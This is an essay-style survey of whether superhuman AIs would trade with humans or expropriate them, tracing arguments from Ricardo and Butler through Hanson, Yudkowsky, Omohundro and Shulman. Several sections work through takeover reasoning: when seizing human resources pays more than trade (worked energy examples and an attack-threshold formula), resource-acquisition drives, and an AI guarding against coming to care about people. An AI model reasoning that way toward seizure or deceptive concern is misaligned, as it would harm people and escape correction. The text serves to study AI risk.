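# Human treatment of animals and colonized peoples as evidence about how stronger AIs would treat humans

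## The argument that stronger AIs would trade, and what a historical comparison can show

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how AIs much more capable than people would treat humans, and both sides cite history. Trade optimism is the view that stronger AIs would gain more from trading with humans, or from keeping shared laws, than from attacking or robbing them. Its critics, many of whom work on AI safety, point out that people, once they were the stronger side, cleared forests where other animals lived, built factory farms and took Indigenous land. Optimists cite other cases, such as small countries that exist safely beside large ones.

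The critics worry about a misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task, and a misaligned one has aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. Nobody has yet observed how such a system treats people, so people often argue from how owners treated horses, or how colonists treated the people whose land they took.

### Trade optimism at its strongest

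The most familiar version of the argument concerns jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the vast majority of people will still have good jobs in a world of very capable AI. A May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib makes a similar case using the example of a master weaver in 1800s Lancashire who is better than the apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins. The master still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice, because time spent winding is time away from the loom. AIs have limited computing power, just as people have limited time, so an AI that uses it on one job can't use it on another. The article acknowledges that this does not settle how the two sides divide the gain, and cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing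 power needed to replicate a worker's skills. That cost could fall very low.

A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on human labour. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, describes a world in which many AIs own property and trade with one another under the same law as people. If a group of them robbed all humans, every AI would learn that ownership no longer protects the owner, and that it could be robbed next. Work and investment would collapse, leaving even the robbers with little to buy. The essay uses Alaska as an example. The state's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. The essay attributes their restraint partly to fellow feeling among Americans, but more to the economic disaster that would follow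 if people stopped trusting property rights.

This reasoning does not require AIs to like people, share their values or buy anything from them. It would cover humans who no longer work and live off rents and dividends. It is harder to rebut than the argument from jobs because cheap machine labour does not weaken it.

The argument only works if there are several AIs that depend on one another. A single AI that outgrew everyone else could take human property without alarming other AI owners, because there would be none. AIs with near-perfect coordination could rob humans and still trust each other, or agree that only AIs may own things. The argument therefore depends heavily on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give AIs time to acquire property under human law, which would give them a reason to preserve that law.

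### Comparative advantage in numbers

The argument from jobs applies the theorem of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* works through a deliberately silly example where a person and an AI can each turn energy into hamburgers or cat videos.

| | Person | AI |
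|---|---|---|
| Energy to make one hamburger | 10,000 joules | 5 joules |
| Energy to make one cat video | 10,000 joules | 20 joules |
| Hamburgers given up to make one video | 1 | 4 |

The AI is 2,000 times better than the person at making hamburgers and 500 times better at making videos, but both still gain from trade. In the time each takes to make a video, the person could make one hamburger and the AI could make four (bottom row), so both are better off if the AI buys videos from the person at any price between one and four hamburgers.

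If one video trades for two hamburgers, the person spends 10,000 joules making a video and gets two hamburgers that would have taken them 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make, so it saves 10 joules.

Now suppose the AI instead takes the person's 10,000 joules, enough for it to make 2,000 hamburgers or 500 videos. It gains a thousand times as much as the 10 joules it saved by trading. This ratio grows as the AI becomes more efficient. An AI ten times as efficient at both tasks would save only 1 joule on the same trade, but would still gain 10,000 by taking the person's energy.

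The post concludes that the AI would attempt the seizure even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, assuming that the person can make a hundred videos a day and that the world lasts only one day. The seized energy would make 50,000 videos, so at those odds the attempt is worth one video on average. This calculation leaves out the trade that a failed attempt might end. A hundred exchanges would save the AI 1,000 joules, while seizure would gain it a million, so if an attack ended the trade, the AI would need a better than one in 1,000 chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile.

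That is still very little protection. Punishment affects the AI's choice far more than trade does. If the AI had an even chance of success, a penalty of 998,000 joules for failure would be just enough to make it indifferent between attacking and trading. That penalty is nearly as large as the gain from a successful attack, because the profit from trade barely reduces it. The post reaches the same conclusion, that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people who already have guarantees but adds no security for people who have none.

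### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem depends on two unstated assumptions, that each party keeps what it owns and that each can refuse the deal and live on its own. A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses, such as what it can produce by working its own land.

Both assumptions hold in the original example, which makes them easy to miss. David Ricardo, in *On Foreign Trade* (1817), supposed that England needed the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine, while Portugal needed 90 and 80. Portugal needs less labour for both goods, but if England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England still saves the work of 20 men and Portugal the work of 10. Neither country can seize the other's fields, and either could refuse to trade and make both goods itself.

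Ricardo also said that the exchange depends on capital staying in its own country, a condition that bears directly on AI. If capital moved freely, he wrote, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. He thought this didn't happen because owners feared for their money abroad and were attached to home. Sunlight, land and electricity are not tied to one use in this way, and whoever controls them can put them to whichever use yields most.

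Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading critic of the trade argument, makes a related point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth...* (2024). The arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour will remain available, but workers have to eat, and a horse's work does not always pay for its hay. Yudkowsky adds that Europeans did not necessarily profit more from Native Americans' labour than from their land.

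The pseudonymous writer Sherrinford, in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), agrees with the conclusion but thinks these examples make it unclear what the theorem covers. Horses could not opt out, so they never traded with their owners, and what happened to them does not contradict the theorem. Ricardo's model does imply that Europe could have grown richer by trading peacefully and leaving Native Americans their land, but it does not rule out that Europe could have grown even richer by taking the land.

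Sherrinford then imagines an evil Ricardo, in whose model a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on his preferences, because their alternative is now death. A slave-owner can likewise use comparative advantage to decide which slave should do which job. The result is bleaker in the cat video example if the AI has the same control. It would get one video by giving the 10,000 joules to the person and 500 by using them itself.

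An older argument reaches the same conclusion without economics. In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined people living among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He argued that people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could own nothing against their masters' will, and only compassion would restrain the masters. *Hume on Resentment* interprets the passage to mean that true society exists only among rough equals, whose interests help to determine its rules.

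Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Indians as to animals, and that they abandoned justice and even humane treatment. His use of "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken.

The property-rights argument can be read as an answer to Hume. In his thought experiment, the weak have only their own resentment to protect them. *The case for AI property rights* relies instead on the alarm of other strong parties. Hume came close to the idea that weakness is less dangerous when the stronger side is divided when he discussed women. He wrote that men acting together had everywhere been strong enough to deny women property, but that women were commonly able to break up the alliance through their hold on individual men.

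### Three kinds of harm

Displacement happens when the stronger party wants something that the weaker one depends on. A farmer who clears a forest may have no interest in the animals that live there. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about people, people tend to die as a side effect.

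Factory farms and slave plantations, by contrast, exist because the victims' bodies or labour are useful, so the stronger party has a reason to keep the victims alive and may breed more of them. Ranchers who shoot wolves have a third motive, to remove a threat. The three motives often occur together, as when colonists took a people's land, fought those who resisted, and forced the survivors to work.

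As the gap in power widens, displacement probably gets worse, since the stronger party can reach more of what it wants, but use of the victim's body or labour should decline once machines do everything more efficiently. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. If that is right, a superintelligence would have little reason to farm or enslave them. Factory farming would then be poor evidence of what AIs would want from people, though it may still be good evidence of how little a party can care about suffering it profits from.

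Removing a threat differs from the other motives because a weaker victim is a smaller threat. Hume's helpless creatures would be safe from harm of this kind. The danger is greatest while each side can still hurt the other. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model this situation in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other permanently, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that both sides can benefit from many small exchanges.

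### What a comparison can show

A historical comparison can prove that an outcome is possible, suggest how often it happens, or show a mechanism that might operate again. Each use needs different evidence, and much of the disagreement over AI analogies arises because people offer evidence for one use as if it supported another.

One sound historical case is enough to show that an outcome is possible. A single profitable robbery refutes the claim that gains from trade always protect the weaker party. The claim that stronger parties always rob weaker ones also fails if even one weak neighbour was left in peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes arguments that give an idea enough support to deserve investigation from arguments that assign it a probability, and warns that it is hard to translate between the two. A vivid case of conquest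 can make AI takeover worth investigating without showing that it is likely.

Estimating how often an outcome occurs requires a fair collection of cases, and almost nobody in this dispute has one. Writers pick examples to frighten or reassure readers, such as a chimpanzee that attacks its keeper or a golden retriever. Even an honest writer would have trouble deciding what counts as one case. The colonization of North America could be one case or several hundred, one for each people the settlers met, and every species of plankton that people ignore could count as peaceful coexistence. These choices could make the same outcome look rare or common without any new facts.

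A mechanism is more promising evidence because we can check each part of it. In her 1966 account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mary Hesse required that the features two cases share be causally connected to the outcome in question, and that the new case not be known to lack any essential part of that cause. A 1785 argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid shows why a list of resemblances is not enough. Reid reasoned that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but they were not the ones that life depends on.

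Hesse's conditions weaken the analogies that both camps use. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* lists some causes of the peace between large and small countries: hardly any country is better than its neighbours at everything, much of a country's value lies in people and infrastructure that an invader would have to win over or rebuild, and governments fear losses and must persuade their elites and voters to support a war. These causes might all be absent for an AI with a 500-fold advantage and no voters. The comparison with factory farming has the same problem, since factory farming depends on a taste for meat that AIs do not have.

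### Four questions for every case

Four questions bring out whether the causes in a historical case carry over to AI.

To bargain, two sides need a common means of communication and a way to make promises binding. People cannot strike a deal with ants, but AIs and people can already talk, so in this respect their dealings are more like those between human groups. Binding promises are harder to secure. *The case for AI property rights* notes that even rational parties can fail to reach a deal when they hide what they know or cannot bind their future selves. A party that expects to be far stronger next year will find it especially hard to bind its future self.

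*Is the weaker side worth more than the resources it occupies?* The subsistence cost is the resources a person or animal needs to stay alive and be replaced by offspring. A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AIs can fully replace humans using fewer physical resources, humans will keep a comparative advantage only in theory, and the resources that sustain them would be better used for more AI labour. People who securely own their land and live on it by their own work don't face this test, because they can survive even if they are worth nothing to anyone else.

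**Do both sides live under one legal order?** *The case for AI property rights* points out that a man who sells ice cream on the beach is far less sophisticated than Amazon but is still safe from it. The essay holds that profitable expropriation has often involved armed groups that shared no law. But one legal order is not enough, because enslaved people in the American South lived under the same law as their owners, and that law made them property. The answer counts as a yes only if the weaker side can own things and enforce its claims.

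*Does the stronger side care about the weaker?* Hume thought that only such care could protect the helpless. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that a superintelligence would spare humanity only if it cared about humanity and wanted to preserve it. Trade optimists try to show that favorable answers to the other three questions could protect the weaker side even if the stronger side doesn't care about it.

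Alaska cannot settle that disagreement, because every theory in the dispute predicts that Alaskans will be safe. They can negotiate, they produce more than they consume, they have the same courts as other Americans, and other Americans care about them, so the answer to all four questions is yes. Working horses in 1900 are a better test. They could not bargain and had no property, so they depended on the value of their work and on their owners' affection. Motor vehicles then took away the value of that work, and horse numbers fell despite any affection their owners felt.

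## 1863 to 2009: from horses and dogs to the case for trade and law

Writers were already comparing people to working horses when horses were still widely used for work. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter applied Darwin's theory to watches and steam engines less than four years after Darwin published it. Later writers reused Butler's comparison or substituted other animals, and they reached both hopeful and fearful conclusions. By 2009 the economist Robin Hanson had mostly stopped using animal comparisons and was asking what keeps a retired foreigner safe.

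### Horses, dogs and sheep

Butler thought machines develop much as species do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People keep giving machines more power and better ways to regulate themselves, and he expected self-regulation to become for machines what intellect is for people. Humans would then be the inferior race, and would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

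Samuel Butler expected humans to be comfortable under the rule of machines. He wrote that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness", and he believed that eating meat had added more to animals' happiness than it had taken away. He thought machines would have even less reason to be cruel, since they could not eat humans.

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to build new machines, feed and repair them, and dispose of the dead ones. He argued that if every animal in Great Britain except humans died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines without people would be as badly off or worse. His humans are therefore safe for the same reason a useful horse is, because their usefulness outweighs the burden of keeping them.

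He also saw how this could end, though he contradicted himself. He first wrote that humans would always make the new machines. A few lines later he allowed that machines might eventually reproduce by themselves, because people had an interest in bringing that about and would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He thought this was very remote, but if it happened, his argument for kindness would no longer apply.

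The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this, but the demand doesn't depend on machines being cruel, because he objected to servitude even under a kind master. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) repeats the comparison with the horse and dog, this time as the excuse of people willing to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they will probably be better off in it.

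The same disagreement resurfaced in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired. Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski imagined a small elite that controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. A kind elite might engineer everyone else to be content, leaving them happy but not free, like domestic animals. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

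Butler's letter and Kaczynski's passage both predict contented humans but differ over whether contentment is good enough. The forecast "machines will treat us like dogs" is therefore ambiguous even among people who agree about how dogs are treated. Butler also considered only animals that people keep for use or pleasure. He left out wild animals, which are better evidence of what happens to creatures the stronger side doesn't need.

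### Good's rule

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

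Vinge thought that the machines might wipe humans out, but that this might not be the scariest outcome. He asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He found some of the cruder physical abuses implausible, and worried more that a world run by superhuman minds would still have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, running as components inside larger ones. Some of these might be very human-like, yet so single-minded that a person who behaved that way would end up in a mental hospital. Because the victims would be artificial minds built for the job, this could happen even if human bodies and labor were worth nothing.

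Vinge then recalled the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it. He reported that most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Following the ordinary Golden Rule can benefit a person among equals, who are able to return a favor. Someone who spares a hen gets nothing back from the hen and has no assurance that a future machine will reward them for it.

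Vinge saw a different use for the rule. He suggested that if humans managed to follow it, that might show something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Human conduct would then be a sample of how a much more capable species treats less capable ones. If people are kind to animals when they gain nothing from it, it seems more likely that kindness can come with intelligence, while cruelty makes this seem less likely.

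The evidence from human behavior covers only one species, and Vinge gave a reason to doubt that it applies to AI. When he discussed technology that would make individual humans far more intelligent, he noted that evolution has led people to treat competition as deadly. He wrote that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". If he was right, human cruelty to animals partly reflects our ancestry, and it is evidence about AIs only to the extent that they pick up the same habits.

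### Moravec's marsupials

In a passage of *Robot* (1999) that Joy quoted, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. His example was South America's marsupials, which nobody had set out to harm. They included versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continent to North America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems crossed over and eliminated almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years.

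Moravec oversimplifies the biology. South America still has around a hundred species of opossum, and a relative of theirs has spread north as far as Canada. But his argument about robots doesn't depend on the fossils. He expected robot industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up the price of all three until humans could no longer afford to live and died out.

This danger differs from robbery because no robot in Moravec's account has to break a law or dislike anyone, and each purchase could be voluntary. Trade protects people only if they have something to sell that is worth more than their subsistence cost. Suppose a person needs $20,000 a year to live. If they earn $40,000 in wages, they can no longer support themselves once the cost of living more than doubles, or sooner if robots also push wages down. If they instead own land that rents for $40,000,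 competition for space also raises the rent they collect. Moravec's argument therefore applies much more strongly to workers than to owners. The marsupial example can't show this difference because the marsupials owned nothing.

Moravec himself thought that humans had some temporary protection because real economies are not completely free markets. Governments could tax robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Joy adds that Moravec saw humans' main job in the coming century as keeping the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that require them to be "nice". Human survival would then depend on who controls the government.

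Moravec did not find the prospect gloomy. A review of the book in The Futurist (1999) quotes him calling intelligent machines children of our minds, which would learn human skills and share human goals. He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he saw "no alternative but retirement" for people, and that the trick was to handle it gracefully. This hopeful comparison of people to pensioners became more influential among trade optimists than the extinct marsupials he used to describe the danger.

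### When a stronger system would trade

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued from economic theory rather than from a comparison with animals. In a 2007 talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, he described rational AIs as devices for converting resources into expected utility, which is the total value an AI assigns to the possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. Anything an AI does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and more of these would help with almost any goal. An AI would therefore want resources as an instrumental goal, meaning a goal that serves its other goals.

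Omohundro developed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in February 2008. He called the pursuit of resources a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. When he presented the paper that March, his example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its builders were very careful, he said, it would try to steal resources, with little regard for whom it hurt. In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot is willing to rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. Omohundro added that acquiring resources quickly gives an advantage, since whoever gets them first can use them for longer and keep others out.

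His summary of the 2007 argument lists "rapid physical expansion and imperialism" among the effects of this drive. That is closer to colonial conquest than to anything in Butler. But wanting more resources does not determine how an AI gets them. It might buy them, steal them or look for unclaimed ones, and the drive leads it to choose whichever method uses up the fewest of its own resources, after accounting for risk.

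Omohundro gave reasons why a powerful AI might not simply take what it wants. One was that AIs want to survive, so he thought a social order with something like constitutional protection for personal property would be very important to them. This is an early form of the idea that AIs would need property law for their own sake, though he did not say whether the law would cover people as well.

His other reason was a technique he called energy encryption. A weak system collects ordered energy, such as starlight, and scrambles it so that only the weak system has the key to unscramble it. If a stronger system attacks, the weak one destroys the key and the energy becomes useless to the attacker, which gives the stronger system a motive to trade.

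The idea addresses the weak point of comparative advantage. In the earlier example of the AI that makes hamburgers, seizing the person's 10,000 joules gained the AI a thousand times as much as one trade. If the person could make those joules worthless on capture, the AI would gain nothing by seizing them, and saving even 10 joules would be reason enough to trade.

Humans probably could not use this defense. They can't scramble farmland or the atoms in their own bodies. Even for energy, the defense would protect only what the weaker side has already stored, not the place where it collects more. An attacker could give up the stored energy, take a sunny plain and collect all its sunlight from then on. Similarly, burning that year's harvest would have mattered little to a conqueror who wanted the land.

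Two years later, in *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro extended the idea from energy to whole physical structures. Systems in conflict would make themselves so complex that rivals had to waste resources sensing and modelling them. He called this stand-off "Mutually Assured Distraction". Since all sides would lose resources, they would all have a reason to prefer peace.

Omohundro thought that this could protect weaker systems because it is easier to pose hard problems than to solve them. His argument assumes that P is not equal to NP, a conjecture in computer science which implies that some problems have answers that are quick to check but that no efficient method can find. A weak party could then set puzzles that a much stronger one would need great resources to solve. He claimed only that this appears to let "some range" of weaker entities coexist with stronger ones. He was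 discussing entities that can redesign their own physical form, so humans may well fall outside that range.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it surpassed everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. The answer matters for property rights because a lone dominant AI would have no use for rules about ownership.

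Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would make such a plan believable, and offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

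Hanson then listed conditions that make one competitor more or less likely to dominate, several of which bear on trade and conflict. If a resource is worth much more than the effort of grabbing and defending it, whoever grabs it first gains a further advantage. If firms need inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers gain too. Leaks of information help losers copy winners. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but that success in farming and industry was much less lopsided, which he attributed mainly to leakier information. He argued that anyone who feared domination by one AI should therefore promote the conditions that keep a contest even.

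Yudkowsky accepted the conditions on Hanson's list but thought that AI would meet the dangerous ones. He thought human brains took over the world, and Engelbart did not, because each gain in brains fed more strongly into the next. He added that an AI that seized all the poorly defended computing power on the internet might then defend it against other AIs. There might then be no other party strong enough to insist on property rights.

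Yudkowsky also argued that a single mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if its goals gave a low value to making people unhappy. He thought the crucial question was what such a mind would want, while Hanson was more concerned with whether a single mind would come to dominate.

Hanson's historical cases support his view that gains are spread among many winners, but they are less reassuring about everyone else. He wrote in the same exchange that farmers displaced hunters. Many groups took up farming and no one group captured all the gains, yet this did little for people who kept hunting. Hunters could at least learn to farm, but humans can't become AIs by picking up leaked information, so a balance of power among AIs might leave people in the position of those who kept hunting.

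### Retirees in a foreign country

Hanson set out his own answer the following year in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He had asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want, and most wanted weak ones that stayed lower in status. Two dozen experts at a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

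Hanson asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. He said they would want to live near people they knew and liked, in a place that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Few would look for a nation of short, stupid or sickly people to feel superior to, or choose by comparing answers to a values survey. He applied the same test to immigrants and said people should want capable, law-abiding ones who make good partners.

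Hanson thought that newcomers' values usually matter much less. Newcomers who like hiking may crowd your favorite trails, while local shops will stock more of the food you like if newcomers share your taste. He made exceptions for democracies, where a large number of immigrants might vote to overturn the law under which you prosper, and for very unhappy immigrants, who might revolt.

The argument then differs by era. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be peaceful and as productive as possible, because both sides gain from working together. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to offer. They will be like people choosing a country to retire to, who care much more about whether the locals respect their savings than whether the locals want to hire them.

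Hanson argued that these retirees could be protected because the robots must also keep the peace among themselves. If the robots use the same law with each other as with humans, he wrote, people could have a long and prosperous future in "whatever weird world they conjure". He expected the universe to be so rich that human retirement income would buy a comfortable, if not central, place in it.

Hanson's argument improves on Butler's and on the usual argument from jobs, because his humans do not have to be useful to anyone. It also addresses part of Moravec's worry, since retirees live on what they own. The Foresight Institute, an organization that promotes nanotechnology, recommended the passage on its blog as one of the better accounts of how things should work out.

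J. Storrs Hall, who later wrote *Beyond AI* (2007), had already made a related case for rules over personal will. In *Ethics for Machines* he treated governments as machines and argued that the more autonomous ones, such as liberal Western democracies, had been much less evil than the regimes of men like Stalin and Mao. This is some evidence that impersonal rules can restrain the powerful, but those democracies also needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the citizens could vote.

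### What the retirement argument needs

Like the later case for AI property rights, Hanson's argument needs several AIs that depend on one another. One reader replied under Hanson's post that an even market has existed only when people could stop elites from using their power to cheat. The reader thought this might happen if there were many competing AIs, but not if a single AI held all the power. Hanson's argument therefore depends on how the 2008 dispute is settled, and anyone who sided with Yudkowsky in that dispute has little reason to accept it.

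Even if there are many AIs, Hanson's argument works only if the law they use among themselves is the same law that protects humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the AIs' law could leave humans out, just as humans built legal systems without ever respecting the property rights of the dodo. It adds that until fairly recently people did not respect the property of humans from other cultures either. Hanson therefore needs some reason why an attack on human owners would frighten AI owners. Later arguments for shared law, including *The case for AI property rights* and Salib and Goldstein (2026), are attempts to supply one.

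Hanson's comparison leaves out protections that retirees have and humans would lack. Most workers expect to grow old and live on savings, so they have a personal stake in keeping pensions safe, both for themselves and for their parents. No AI will age into a human, so a rule that took property only from humans would never threaten the AIs that adopted it. A foreign pensioner may also have a home government that can complain on their behalf. Humans would have no such government once AIs were the stronger party everywhere.

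The law must also keep favoring humans after they lose control of it. Hanson's warning about immigrants who vote to change the law applies much more strongly to robots, since they could soon outnumber people. They could then legally transfer most human property by voting for a heavy tax on idle land. Moravec's taxes on robot industries depend on humans holding the power to tax.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today could support many descendants if property stays secure, because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence. Whether this works depends on what people own. A million dollars at 5 percent pays $50,000 a year, which covers a $20,000 cost of living until that cost passes $50,000. If competition from robots raised it by 10 percent a year, that would happen in less than ten years. Rapid growth would probably raise interest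 rates too, but people with fixed incomes could still fall behind, and those with no savings would have nothing to retire on. Hanson acknowledges that war and theft also remain dangers.

Another reader of *Prefer Law To Values* asked why engineers who can build robots that value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. Hanson could answer that robots need not value the law if other robots would punish those that broke it, but this again assumes that there are many robots and that they punish crimes against humans. The reply *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agrees with Hanson that two people who each want pleasure for themselves gain little from sharing that value. But advocates of friendly AI want an AI that wants good things for humans. In principle, that would be far better than trade, just as a world economy run to please you would be worth more to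 you than the chance to do business with it.

In an aside that fits badly with the rest of his case, Hanson wrote that wild animals don't obey the law or keep the peace, that they are hard to form productive relations with, and that people don't actually like them much despite claiming to. Humans differ in one important way, because they can follow a law. But in the later era humans, like wild animals, would have little to offer as partners, and he gave that as one reason for people's dislike. A puzzled reader objected that every generation of Americans since Theodore Roosevelt has supported stronger protection for wild creatures. If so, that protection comes from a change in human values, since the animals still own nothing and have nothing to trade.

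## 2010 to 2016: the replies from cleared forests and displaced horses

Hanson wanted people to worry less about what robots value and more about whether they obey the law. Between 2010 and 2016 a number of writers, several at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a much stronger AI would obey the law only while it benefited from doing so. Their evidence came from ordinary economic history, in which people cleared forests to build houses and farmers stopped keeping horses once they had tractors.

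### Does intelligence bring kindness?

Some optimists expected intelligence to bring good conduct. J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than people, and cited as partial evidence that criminality among humans falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, replied that this pattern may be caused by features of human minds and societies that have little to do with machine intelligence. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environments. A highly intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make a lot of them, but its intelligence is no reason to expect it to be honest or modest.

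Others drew the same hope from history. The survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes scholars who observed that people became less violent and more inclusive as their cultures advanced, and some who expect superintelligent AIs to continue the trend. The survey rejects this inference, partly because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal.

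It also relies on an earlier paper by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), which examines three ways intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might get something in return, acquire a lasting disposition to be good, or value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provide for it.

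LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), a wiki entry that Fox helped to edit, holds that kindness to humans is useful to an AI only while the two sides are roughly equal in power, because a much more intelligent AI would not care about the rewards and punishments that humans could deliver. According to the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon, in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Fox illustrated this point in a 2010 talk with the way people treat animals, particularly horses. A horse can refuse to pull a cart, but its refusal no longer matters once the owner has a truck.

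A lasting disposition to cooperate might be safer than cooperation for gain, because it could survive after the need for it has gone. People prefer partners who are honest even when nobody is checking, so a person who really is honest can do better than one who calculates each time. The LessWrong entry adds that people who begin by cooperating for gain sometimes come to value the good of others for itself, an idea it traces to Immanuel Kant. It argues that a powerful AI would avoid any such change, because an AI that wants paperclips, for example, can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it also cared about people.

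This argument also gives some reason for hope. If an AI acquired real concern for people early on, while it still needed their trust, then by the same reasoning it would have a motive to protect that concern later. But people would have to be able to tell real concern from a good imitation before the AI became too strong to correct.

The remaining possibility is that an AI comes to value human welfare. In Cannon's account of the talk, Fox argued that an AI pursuing a simple goal might use up whatever humans value, and that complex goals would probably be no better, since humanity can survive in very few of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms.

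Cannon agreed that engineers should take great care to build benevolence into AIs, but he thought Fox had taken too narrow a view of animals. He noted that the animal rights movement was gaining influence, although animals can do little to reward or punish anyone. This is a fair objection to the idea that stronger parties are kind only for gain, but it is much weaker evidence that intelligence produces kindness, because the movement appealed to sympathies its audience already had.

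### When fighting pays

Shulman's separate paper, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), considered what an AI would gain from attacking humans. Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would want more resources. Shulman pointed out that whether this leads to an attack depends on how much the AI expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it expects from a successful attack and from a failed one.

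The comparison fits in one line. Let *C* be the value to the AI of cooperating, *W* the value of attacking and winning, and *L* the value of attacking and losing. If *p* is the chance of winning, the AI does better to attack when

*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

Suppose losing is worth 0 to an AI, cooperating 20 and winning 100. The AI should then attack if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. The hamburger-making AI needed a chance of only one in 1,000, because trade was worth so little to it.

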